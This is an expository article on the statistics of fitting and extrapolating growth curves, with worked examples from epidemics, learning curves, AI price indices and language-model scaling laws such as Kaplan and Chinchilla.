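An experiment on compute uses the logarithm of compute in place of time. Spreading the same number of training runs over a millionfold range instead of a thousandfold range cuts the standard error of the bend to a quarter. Researchers can reduce it by a further 40% compared with even spacing if they place half the runs in the middle of the range and a quarter at each end. But with only three levels of compute, they can't check whether the curve is really quadratic.

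The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors in a time series are often correlated. If half of each error carries over to the next observation, a long series holds only about a third as much information about a trend as the same number of independent points would, and the standard error is about 70% larger than the formula gives. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) allows for this by simulating temperature series with a linear trend and persistent errors, then setting a stricter threshold for declaring an acceleration.

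The temperature study also shows how little a curved term adds to a straight line. Over its sample, t² has a correlation of 0.968 with t, which makes the standard error of the quadratic term about four times as large as it would be without a linear term in the model. For t log t, a gentler form of acceleration, the correlation is 0.9988 and the standard error is about 20 times as large. Measuring time from the middle of the record removes the correlation between t and t², but it does not make the estimate more precise, because the estimate still depends on the small part of the variation in t² that a straight line can't account for.

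### Comparing fitted curves

The simplest check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the observations and the fitted curve. If the form is right, they should scatter around zero without a pattern. A straight line fitted to an accelerating series leaves positive residuals at both ends and negative ones in the middle. A slowing series gives the opposite signs. Unlike a single score, the pattern shows which way the curve is wrong, but in a short series noise can hide the pattern or create a false one.

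A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so a fair score must charge for the extra constants. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this with

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(likelihood)

where k is the number of estimated constants and a lower score is better. Adding a quadratic term therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 15 points and normally distributed errors, this means reducing the sum of squared residuals by more than 12%. The usual correction for small samples raises the requirement to 22%.

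AIC is subject to the same limits on precision. In a large sample, it selects the quadratic when the estimate of c is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero. If growth is truly exponential, AIC will still select the quadratic by chance about 16% of the time. If the true acceleration is two standard errors, it will miss it and select the exponential about 28% of the time.

Comparisons also have to use the same output scale. Errors in a fit to y and a fit to ln y are in different units, so the raw likelihoods are not comparable. Box and Cox correct for the change of scale. For a fit to ln y, this means subtracting the sum of ln y over all observations from the log-likelihood. Transforming only the input requires no correction.

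Cross-validation tests a curve's predictions instead of penalising it for extra constants. In the leave-one-out version, analysts remove one observation, fit the curve to the rest and score its prediction of the missing value, then repeat for every observation. A curve that follows the noise scores worse. But most of the removed points have neighbours on both sides, so the method mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. An exponential and a logistic curve can do that equally well and still give different forecasts for the following year.

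A more relevant test is to fit each curve to the early part of the record and compare its forecasts with the later data. This leaves less data for fitting. Holding out the last year of the three-year example leaves ten models over two years and raises the standard error of c from 0.19 to 0.53. Publishing a forecast before the later data exist allows the whole record to be used for fitting and prevents anyone from adjusting the curve after seeing the results, but the forecast takes time to test.

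Refitting the same curve as data arrive shows whether its estimates have settled. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted a generalised S-curve to the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. With data up to 25 May, the curve predicted a final total of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271, and by 6 June it had fallen to 249, just outside the first interval. An interval calculated from one fitted curve covers only the uncertainty in the curve's constants, not the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.

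If two forms score about equally, the data give little reason to prefer one. Other evidence about the process, such as a known ceiling or a coming slowdown in the input, may still make one form more probable. A tie between an exponential and an accelerating curve is not evidence that growth isn't accelerating. Whether a small difference in cross-validation scores is a tie depends on its standard error, which reflects how much the difference varies between observations. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four shapes fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecast should include all the tied forms, with weights explicitly based on the other evidence.

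### A test on epidemic turning points

Epidemics are a useful test because they also grow exponentially at first, researchers understand much of the mechanism, and the turning point comes within weeks. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examines whether data from the growth phase of COVID-19 in Spain could have predicted its peak.

Their model divides the population into people who are susceptible, confined, infected, or recovered or dead. Infected people infect others at rate β and recover or die at a combined rate of m. While few people have caught the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − m. Once a lockdown begins, susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p. Growth then slows towards a new long-run rate:

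βp/(p + q) − m

If this rate is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, they go back to growing exponentially, but more slowly, until susceptible people start to run out. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so you can't tell from the bend alone whether a lockdown is strong enough.

The researchers fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% forecast interval ranged from infections flattening to infections growing exponentially. The lockdown produced a peak for only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data.

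Infections in Spain peaked around 18 April. That doesn't prove the 26% wrong, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The forecast, like any extrapolated curve, depended on conditions staying the same.

Castro and colleagues then removed measurement error by generating data from the model, using typical parameter values from the Spanish fit. Infections in this simulated epidemic doubled every 1.7 days at first and eventually about every 31 days, so the lockdown failed. When they fitted the model to the growth phase alone, they still got a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed and a wide range of possible paths. Adding observations did not always narrow the range.

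The paper concludes that the difficulty is not due to bad data, but the simulation only partly supports this. Perfect data from a known formula would in principle determine its constants. Some doubt remained here because the fitting method estimated the size of the noise along with the other constants, instead of assuming there was none, and used an approximate solution of the equations. The fall from 26% to 3% also suggests that noise caused much of the doubt about whether Spain would reach a peak. The paper's conclusion has stronger support for the size and timing of what followed, which stayed uncertain even with clean data because small differences in a growth rate compound.

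The later course remained uncertain even after the peak. The model fitted the Spanish data up to 9 May well, but its estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months. In fits made around and after the peak, observations began to depart from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

Castro and colleagues also point out that ordinary S-curves, such as generalised logistic curves, always level off, so they can't represent an epidemic that slows and then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate. Fitting an S-curve to a series that has started to bend will produce an estimated ceiling whether or not a ceiling exists. Testing for a ceiling therefore requires comparing the S-curve with a curve that can slow without levelling off.

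## Common errors in fitting growth curves

An analyst can fit the wrong curve even to a long, accurate record. Most of the errors below are easy to miss because they produce a fit that looks good on a chart.

### Fitting on the wrong error scale

Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between curve and data. When it is applied to raw values, the largest observations dominate that sum. Suppose an output doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, and each measurement is off by 20%. The first point's squared gap from the true curve is 0.04, and the last point's is about 42,000. The fitted curve will pass close to the last few points, and the first few will barely affect it. A sigmoid fitted to raw time horizons has this weakness, because the few longest horizons largely determine its ceiling.

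A fit to the logarithms gives errors of the same percentage the same weight throughout. Which method is right depends on how the errors arise. For a power law, the two possibilities are

additive errors: y = ax^b + ε

multiplicative errors: y = ax^b · e^ε

where ε is random noise of constant size. Raw values suit additive errors and logarithms suit multiplicative ones. If the errors are additive, a log fit gives the smallest values too much influence. With an error of 0.9 in either direction, a true value of 1 becomes 0.1 or 1.9, which is 2.3 too low or 0.6 too high in natural logarithms. The same error hardly moves a value of 1,000.

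Xiao, White and colleagues (2011), in *On the use of log-transformation vs. nonlinear regression*, compared two ways to fit a power law: linear regression on log-transformed data and nonlinear regression on the raw data. They used 471 biological data sets, most of them on how an animal's or plant's traits change with its size. They took realistic constants from each data set, simulated new data with known errors and fitted the results both ways. When errors were multiplicative, the log fit estimated the exponent better for 91% of the sets of constants. When errors were additive, the raw fit did better for more than 99% of the 239 sets that gave valid simulations. In some cases, the wrong method gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true exponent only about 20% of the time. In the real data, multiplicative errors fitted better in 69% of cases and additive errors in 17%, and 15%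 were unclear.

The choice between fitting a power law to logged or raw data can decide a scientific dispute. Theory predicts that a mammal's metabolic rate rises as the 0.75th power of its body mass. From the same measurements, a log fit gives an exponent of 0.74 (interval 0.71 to 0.76) and a raw fit gives 0.91 (interval 0.88 to 0.94). An animal ten times as heavy would use 5.5 times as much energy under the first exponent and 8.1 times as much under the second. Xiao and colleagues found overwhelming support in these data for multiplicative errors, which the log fit assumes, so the evidence favours 0.74.

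Researchers can assume additive errors without realizing it, because most statistical packages make that assumption when they fit a curve directly, as Mascaro, Litton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry*. They show that the resulting equations can bias estimates of the total biomass in young forests by up to 100%.

Knowing how the data were measured is the best guide to the error scale. Without that knowledge, analysts can compare the small-sample version of AIC for the two error models, calculating both likelihoods for the original values. Xiao and colleagues treat a difference of 2 or less as a tie and average the two estimates, weighting each model in proportion to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the model's score minus the lower score. A difference of 2 gives weights of 73% and 27%. Even when one error model was exactly right, the comparison gave a wrong or unclear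 answer in over 10% of data sets for more than half of the simulated settings.

Converting a log fit's predictions back to ordinary units can underestimate the mean. If the errors in ln y are normally distributed, e raised to the predicted logarithm is the median of y. The mean is higher, because an error of +0.5 in the logarithm adds 65% while an error of −0.5 subtracts only 39%. If the errors have standard deviation s, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, so the median is about 12% below the mean at s = 0.5 and 39% below at s = 1. Newman (1993), in *Regression analysis of log-transformed data*, notes that researchers seldom correct for this, although the correction is easy to calculate.

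The factor e^(s²/2) can make predictions worse if the errors aren't normal. Giles (2014) describes an alternative from the statistician Naihua Duan, which multiplies the prediction by the average of e^(residual) over all observations. With residuals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the factor is the average of 0.61, 1 and 1.65, or 1.09. A correction is useful when budgeting for a hundred AI models, which requires the mean cost, but not when forecasting the cost of a typical model, which is the median. If the noise is constant, the correction multiplies the whole curve by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

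### Averaging curves with different rates

An average of many exponentials is not an exponential unless they all have the same rate. The classic case comes from the psychology of learning. Suppose each student's probability of error after practice time t is e^(−μt), where μ is that student's learning rate, and that learning rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Its density is

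f(μ) = μ^(a−1) e^(−μ/b) / (Γ(a) b^a)

where a sets the shape, b sets the scale and Γ(a)b^a makes the total probability 1. The average error is the integral of e^(−μt) f(μ) over all positive μ. Combining the two exponentials gives

average error = [1/(Γ(a) b^a)] ∫ μ^(a−1) e^(−μ(t + 1/b)) dμ

This integral equals Γ(a)/(t + 1/b)^a, and the expression simplifies to

average error = (1 + bt)^(−a)

The average error is an exact power law in 1 + bt, although each student's error falls exponentially. Its proportional rate of decline is ab/(1 + bt), which starts at the mean learning rate, ab, and decreases because fast learners soon stop making errors and most of the remaining errors come from slow ones. With a and b both equal to 1, the average error is still 10% after nine units of practice, while a student with the mean learning rate would be at about 0.01%.

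*Power laws of learning and forgetting* shows that averaging exponential learning curves gives an exact power law only if the learning rates follow a gamma distribution. Other distributions come close. If learning rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero, the average approaches a curve proportional to 1/t. In the paper's simulations of small experiments, with 20 practice sessions and no noise, a power law fitted the averaged curve better than an exponential once the average included more than a few people. Averaging over items has the same effect, so even one student's results can follow a power law if some words are harder to learn than others.

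Psychologists had long accepted a "power law of practice", in which the time needed for a task falls as a power of the number of attempts. *The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) tested it by fitting power and exponential curves to data from individual learners. It covered 40 data sets from 24 experiments, with 475 people and 7,910 separate learning series. The exponential curve fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

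That result is strong evidence against the power law but doesn't establish the simple exponential. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that both curves assume improvement is fastest at the start and then slows steadily, which some learners' results contradict. For a clear majority of the types of task they examined, they favour a delayed exponential, which allows improvement to begin slowly.

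The same averaging effect appears in AI. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Yet the average failure rate over a whole set of problems often falls as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed both patterns in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which tested the Pythia family of language models on 128 mathematics problems. They measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate when failures are rare.

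A model's average failure rate after k attempts depends on p, its chance of solving each problem in one attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k, this rate follows k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. The exponent b therefore depends on how many very hard problems the benchmark contains, and changing the benchmark can change b even if the model stays the same. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b with roughly a tenth of the usual error by fitting the distribution of p first.

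Adding growing exponentials together produces the opposite illusion, because the total appears to accelerate. The total's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares. Faster-growing parts gain share, so the average rises, at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. Suppose one product earns $99 million and grows 10% a year while another earns $1 million and doubles every year. Total revenue grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 72% in the tenth, although each product's growth rate stays constant.

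The total's growth rate really does rise, but only toward the 100% a year of the faster product, whereas a superexponential curve fitted to the first ten years would keep accelerating. The safest remedy is to fit each series separately and add the forecasts. If a single summary curve is necessary, averaging the logarithms preserves the exponential shape, because the mean of straight lines is a straight line whose slope is the mean growth rate.

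### Leaving out a floor or misplacing the start

Many falling outputs approach a floor above zero. A language model's loss can't reach zero, for instance, because no model can predict text perfectly. The appropriate curve is then

y = c + ax^(−b)

where c is the floor. Only y − c follows a power law, so a plot of log y against log x bends. Its slope at any point is −b(y − c)/y, which shrinks as y nears the floor. The table shows this for c = 1, a = 10 and b = 0.5.

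| x | y | y − c | Slope on log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 million | 1.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

When y falls towards a floor of 1, an analyst who doesn't subtract that floor would conclude that the power law had broken down, even though the part of y above the floor still shrinks tenfold with every hundredfold increase in x. Setting the floor too high causes the opposite error. Subtracting 1.05 instead of 1 makes the log-log slope steepen from −0.51 over the first hundredfold increase to −0.64 over the second, so progress seems to accelerate.

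Leaving out the floor can also change which family of curves fits best. Discussing memory and practice curves, Anderson (1999) reports the objection that most power-law fits had ignored the intercept, the minimum response time that remains however much a person practises. An exponential may fit better once the intercept is included.

The input variable must also be measured from the correct starting point. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and the manufacturer had already made 1,000 units before the records began. When recorded production doubles from 100 to 200, true production rises only from 1,100 to 1,200, and cost falls by 3%. When recorded production doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the missing units hardly matter, and cost falls by 19%. Learning appears to speed up even though its rate per doubling is constant. A power law in time is distorted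 in the same way if the analyst measures time from too late a date. Measuring from too early a date makes the slope too steep at first.

The remedy is to estimate the floor or starting point together with the other constants and report its uncertainty interval. In a short series this interval is often wide, because a change in the floor can offset a change in the exponent. Outside evidence then helps more than a better method of fitting. A company's early sales records may show how much was produced before the data begin, and physical limits may set a minimum cost.

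### Selecting points and hitting ceilings

Charts of technical progress often include only models that set a record. A record score reflects luck as well as ability, and the luck in the best score tends to grow with the number of models. If ten models have equal ability and the noise in the natural logarithm of their measured performance has a standard deviation of 0.5, the best result is on average about 2.2 times the typical one. With 100 models, it is about 3.5 times. An increase from 10 models a year to 100 would raise the apparent frontier by about 60% even if the models were no more capable.

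Records also appear in data with no trend. If 100 equally good models are released in sequence, about five will set a new record by chance, including the first. The gaps between these records tend to lengthen, which looks like slowing progress. Retesting record holders on fresh tasks removes much of the luck. Fitting all the models, or a fixed number of leading ones per period, avoids the problem of a changing pool of models, but the curve then describes typical or leading models instead of the single best one.

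Choosing two end points is an extreme form of selection. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a headline 600-fold fall in the price of AI models, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. (A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word.) The paper also reports that the median price fell at least 60-fold, from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Both comparisons imply a roughly fourfold fall each year, so the headline figure is larger mainly because it covers a longer period. But prices in the data ranged from $0.01 to $150. Ending the comparison at the cheapest model would give a 6,000-fold fall, and ending it at the most expensive, OpenAI's o1-pro, would give a 2.5-fold rise.

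Because percentage scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, they can seem to speed up or slow down when ability is rising steadily. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every six months. From a starting point of 50%, its score rises to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%, so the gains shrink from 17 points to 5. Over the previous two years, the same doubling would have raised the score from 6% to 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%, and the growing gains would have looked like acceleration.

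Tests become less informative gradually as scores approach the maximum. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a study that uses benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality, counted how many of ten benchmarks leading models had saturated. The count was one, three or six, depending on whether saturation meant scoring within 2, 5 or 10 percentage points of full marks. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also put the practical ceiling below 100%. Before interpreting a slowdown as a loss of momentum, analysts should check whether the same models are still improving on a harder test.

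### Choosing the window

The months an analyst includes can change a trend's direction. Zhu estimates the price of completing a task with AI by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. Zhu then uses a regression to separate price changes from changes in the models' capability, running it on a window of consecutive months, moving the window forward a month at a time and joining the resulting price changes into one series.

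With a 7-month window, the price per task more than doubles each year (0.79 in natural logarithms, 95% interval −0.16 to 1.75). With a 13-month window, it falls by 38% a year (−0.48, 95% interval −1.45 to 0.62). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes whether the price rose or fell.

The two results also cover different periods. The first price change can be calculated only once a window is full, so the 7-month series runs from September 2025 to July 2026 and the 13-month series from March to July 2026. The change of sign may reflect those different months as much as the length of the window.

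The paper's first version concluded from the shorter window that the price per task had stopped falling while the price per token was still dropping. The interval for the difference between the two trends, 0.02 to 1.95, barely excluded zero. The difference had the opposite sign with the 13-month window, but Zhu did not treat that result as evidence because it rested on only five monthly changes. The revised version rightly withdraws the claim. The original problem would have been hard to spot from the interval alone, which did not account for the choice of window.

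The end points also affected the estimated fall in the price per token. In the first version, the quality-adjusted price fell by 52% a year between January 2025 and August 2026. But the August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies. For the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the drop in August reflected the change of source. Ending in July reduces the fall to 40% a year, and starting a month later reduces it to 35%. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total decline, and the index did not fall in the last seven months, so a single annual rate describes the series poorly.

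Analysts can choose the window before looking at the result, then repeat the fit for every reasonable start and end date. When they compare two methods, they should use the same months for both. A trend that depends on one or two observations needs an explanation of what happened on those dates.

### Overstating the precision of a fit

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. Almost any rising curve will account for most of the variation in a rising series, so an R² close to 1 does not prove that the curve has the right form, though it is often treated as proof. In a noise-free version of the earlier three-year example, the doubling time shortens from 9 months to 2.6, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the data, which assumes a constant doubling time, still has an R² of about 0.98.

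R² rises with the length of the record, even when the curve is equally correct. For an exponential with a doubling time of four months and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural log, R² is about 0.6 over one year and 0.93 over three. R² values for raw and logged data are not comparable, because they describe variation in different quantities. Forecasts of new data and the pattern of the residuals are better tests of a curve's form.

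Counting related observations as independent also creates false precision. Models from one company often share data and methods, so if one lies above the trend, the next probably will too. Repeated entries for one model add even less information. Zhu's data include models that run at several levels of reasoning effort but have a single price. Zhu therefore gives each of such a model's k entries a weight of 1/k, and calculates standard errors that allow one product's errors to be correlated across months. Plotting each residual against the previous one, or colouring residuals by company, will show most of these problems.

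Ignoring a correlation between errors can make an interval too wide as well as too narrow. When two quantities have positively correlated errors, part of the error cancels in their difference, so the difference is more certain than it would be if the errors were independent. In the first version of Zhu's paper, treating the estimates for successive months as independent made the typical standard error of a monthly price change more than seven times too large. The resulting intervals included negative price levels, which are impossible.

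Many trends also use estimates from an earlier fit, such as time horizons, as their data. Treating such figures as exact usually makes the final interval too narrow. If the uncertain figures are the input, random errors can also flatten the fitted slope, which is multiplied by

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

If the true logarithms of compute have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted exponent is 0.8 times the true one, so a true exponent of 0.5 appears as 0.4.

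Zhu's capability scores are estimates too. If they are treated as exact, the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price falls by 0.89 a year. The paper's main method draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability, repeats the regression with each set and combines the results, which gives a fall of 0.51 a year. The price falls either way, but the choice of method affects the estimated rate about as much as sampling error does. Zhu says it isn't possible to tell from the data which treatment is correct, so any account of the result should include both figures.

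Intervals can also be too narrow for simpler reasons, as a later refit of DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law showed. An interval much narrower than the noise and number of observations justify is a reason to recheck the calculation.

Tests designed for another kind of power law can also give false confidence. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) is a standard guide to testing power laws, but it covers frequency distributions, such as how many cities there are of each size, not how an output changes with time or an input. Its criticism of fitting straight lines to log-log histograms therefore doesn't apply to a log-log regression of cost on production. Its methods would suit the distribution of success rates across problems in Schaeffer's study of repeated attempts, but not the curve of failures against attempts. Its advice to compare a power law with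 plausible alternatives applies to both distributions and curves.

### Extrapolating by eye

People who extend a curve without calculating tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants the start of an exponential series, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to estimate a later value. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than 10% of the correct answer. The error grew with the growth rate, and explaining exponential growth to participants beforehand did not help.

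In *Analyzing the Misperception of Exponential Growth in Graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, as if they sometimes took them for quadratic curves. The bias was smaller when the vertical axis was logarithmic, when the graph showed a clean curve instead of noisy points, and among people who knew more mathematics. However, a logarithmic axis doesn't show whether exponential growth will continue.

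### A procedure for fitting a growth curve

The order of these steps matters, because choices about the data become harder to make fairly once the analyst has seen the fitted trend.

1. Name the input, the output and its unit. Write down which observations qualify and which dates the fit will cover, and list every change of source or measuring method in that period.
2. Plot the individual series before combining them. If they grow at different rates, fit them separately.
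3. Decide from the measuring process whether errors are additive or multiplicative. If that is unclear, compare the two error models on the original scale and average the estimates when the scores are tied.
4. List the curves that the process could plausibly produce, including at least one that slows down and one that accelerates. Add a floor, ceiling or starting point where the process has one, and use outside evidence to limit its value.
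5. Fit all the curves to the same observations. Plot the residuals against the input, against time and by company or product. A bend suggests the wrong curve or offset, and clusters suggest related errors.
6. Repeat the fit with other start and end dates, without each of the most influential points, and with all models in place of record holders. Report the range of results.
7. Carry the uncertainty of any estimated inputs or outputs into the final interval, for example by repeating the whole calculation with values drawn from their error distributions.
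8. Forecast observations that played no part in the fit, and compare the errors with those of a simple benchmark such as a constant growth rate.
9. Publish the forecast from every curve that remains plausible, and say whether it refers to the median or the mean. State in advance which future observation would count against each curve.

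## Controlled experiments on compute and model performance

In a scaling experiment, researchers train a set of AI models with different amounts of compute, keep the training method and the source of data the same, and record each model's performance. Each performance result is paired with a known amount of compute, so the shape of the curve doesn't depend on how fast compute grew over the years. Researchers can't isolate the effect of compute this way from historical records, because compute, research effort and algorithms all advanced together.

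Because the researchers choose the amount of compute, these experiments can show what more compute does for one training method. They can't show how fast AI improves over time, because developers also change their methods and spend more each year. They also can't show that the curve continues beyond the largest run, or how useful a given improvement is.

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. Keeping everything else fixed while varying compute is difficult, because more compute means a larger model, more text or both, and large models need different settings from small ones. Each point on the curve should be the best result achievable with that amount of compute. If the settings suit only one end of the range, they bend the curve in a way that can be mistaken for an effect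 of compute.

### The 2020 power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted one power law for each possible limit on performance:

limited by model size: L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

limited by data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

limited by compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

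L is the loss, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The compute law assumes the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget.

With an exponent of 0.05, doubling compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which is a fall of 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. Under the other two laws, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data or 9,000 times the parameters.

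Kaplan and colleagues report that the power law between loss and compute held over eight orders of magnitude. That range is wide enough to distinguish a power law from a logarithm, since a logarithmic curve through the same end points would differ by about 10% in the middle. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of the range, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

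### Chinchilla

The 2020 laws also implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute.

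They attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually to near zero by the end of training. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for all models and recorded losses partway through, when the rate was still high. These losses were higher than those of models whose schedules ended at that point, so training on little text looked less effective than it was. The distortion was greatest at small budgets, where it favoured smaller models trained on more text. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

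Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across all training runs, they compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, and they fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other terms are the loss added because the model and its training are finite.

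They then tested the recommended split between model size and data by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. The comparison was an out-of-sample test of the split, but it couldn't show how loss changes as compute grows, because it included only two models with about equal compute.

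### What was wrong with the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have the underlying data, so they recovered 245 points from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula's constants to the other 240.

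| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| Model-size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. This is inconsistent with the rest of the paper, in which Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the other two methods supported. The refit also gives about 20.

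Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two mistakes. First, the published paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a data set of 10¹¹ tokens, this inflates the data term by 13%, enough to noticeably bias the predictions. The second mistake was in how the constants were fitted. The fitting program adjusts them until further changes hardly reduce the misfit. Hoffmann's team averaged the misfit over all models instead of summing it, which made the reductions so small that the program stopped before it reached the best values.

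Early stopping also made the margins of error too narrow. The team had estimated them by fitting the formula to random resamples of the data, but each fit barely moved from its starting values. This gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit's 80% interval is about 50 times as wide.

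A second reconstruction, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), used 115 data points and found an interval more than 40 times as wide as the original. Its central estimate was about 0.50, which still supports the advice to scale model size and data together. The paper suggests that the original interval was so narrow because each refit started from the finished fit. But one of Hoffmann's lead authors has confirmed the early stopping, so early stopping is the better-supported explanation.

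### The effect of the floor

The formula also gives a curve of loss against compute. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss over N gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). With the refitted constants, the exponent is −0.178. The table uses the best split for each budget.

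| Compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Fall in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.74 | |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 | 4% |

Under Kaplan's law, the loss would fall by 21% in every row. Here the falls get smaller because only the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law. Halving that part takes about 49 times the compute, wherever on the curve a developer starts. The floor is 1.82, so no amount of compute can halve a loss that starts below 3.63. The well-known estimate that halving the loss takes a million times the compute comes from Kaplan's law, which has no floor.

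The lower rows are extrapolations, because the fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁶ operations, the standard error of the floor is about half of the loss that remains above it, so the data give only a very rough estimate of how much improvement is left at that scale.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula's forecasts. The formula describes Hoffmann's fixed-budget data well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends treating a fitted exponent as a description of only the range it was fitted to, because the slope can differ in other ranges.

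Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but many developers no longer aim for that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some deliberately train small models on far more text. They accept a higher loss for the same training compute because smaller models are cheaper to run, so a chart of commercial models will not follow the experimental curve.

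### Choices that papers don't report

Researchers were able to find the errors in the Chinchilla fit because the paper included a detailed chart and described its method. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most disclose less. Of these, 45 state a fitted law, but only 28 describe how they fitted it, 19 provide their analysis code and 17 provide the scores or the models. Most do not meaningfully test their law. The experiments are also small compared with the systems they inform. Only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

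Li and colleagues then refitted power laws to the reconstructed Chinchilla data, to another team's models and to their own, changing one decision at a time. Several decisions mattered a great deal:

- When they kept only models with fewer than 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for large budgets. When they kept only models with more than 22, it recommended more than 22. An experiment that never tries the right ratio will not find it.
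- Using one learning rate for every model size, instead of searching for the best rate at each, changed the result dramatically.
- On the reconstructed data, starting the fitting program from Hoffmann's published constants gave almost the same constants back, although a wider search found a better fit.
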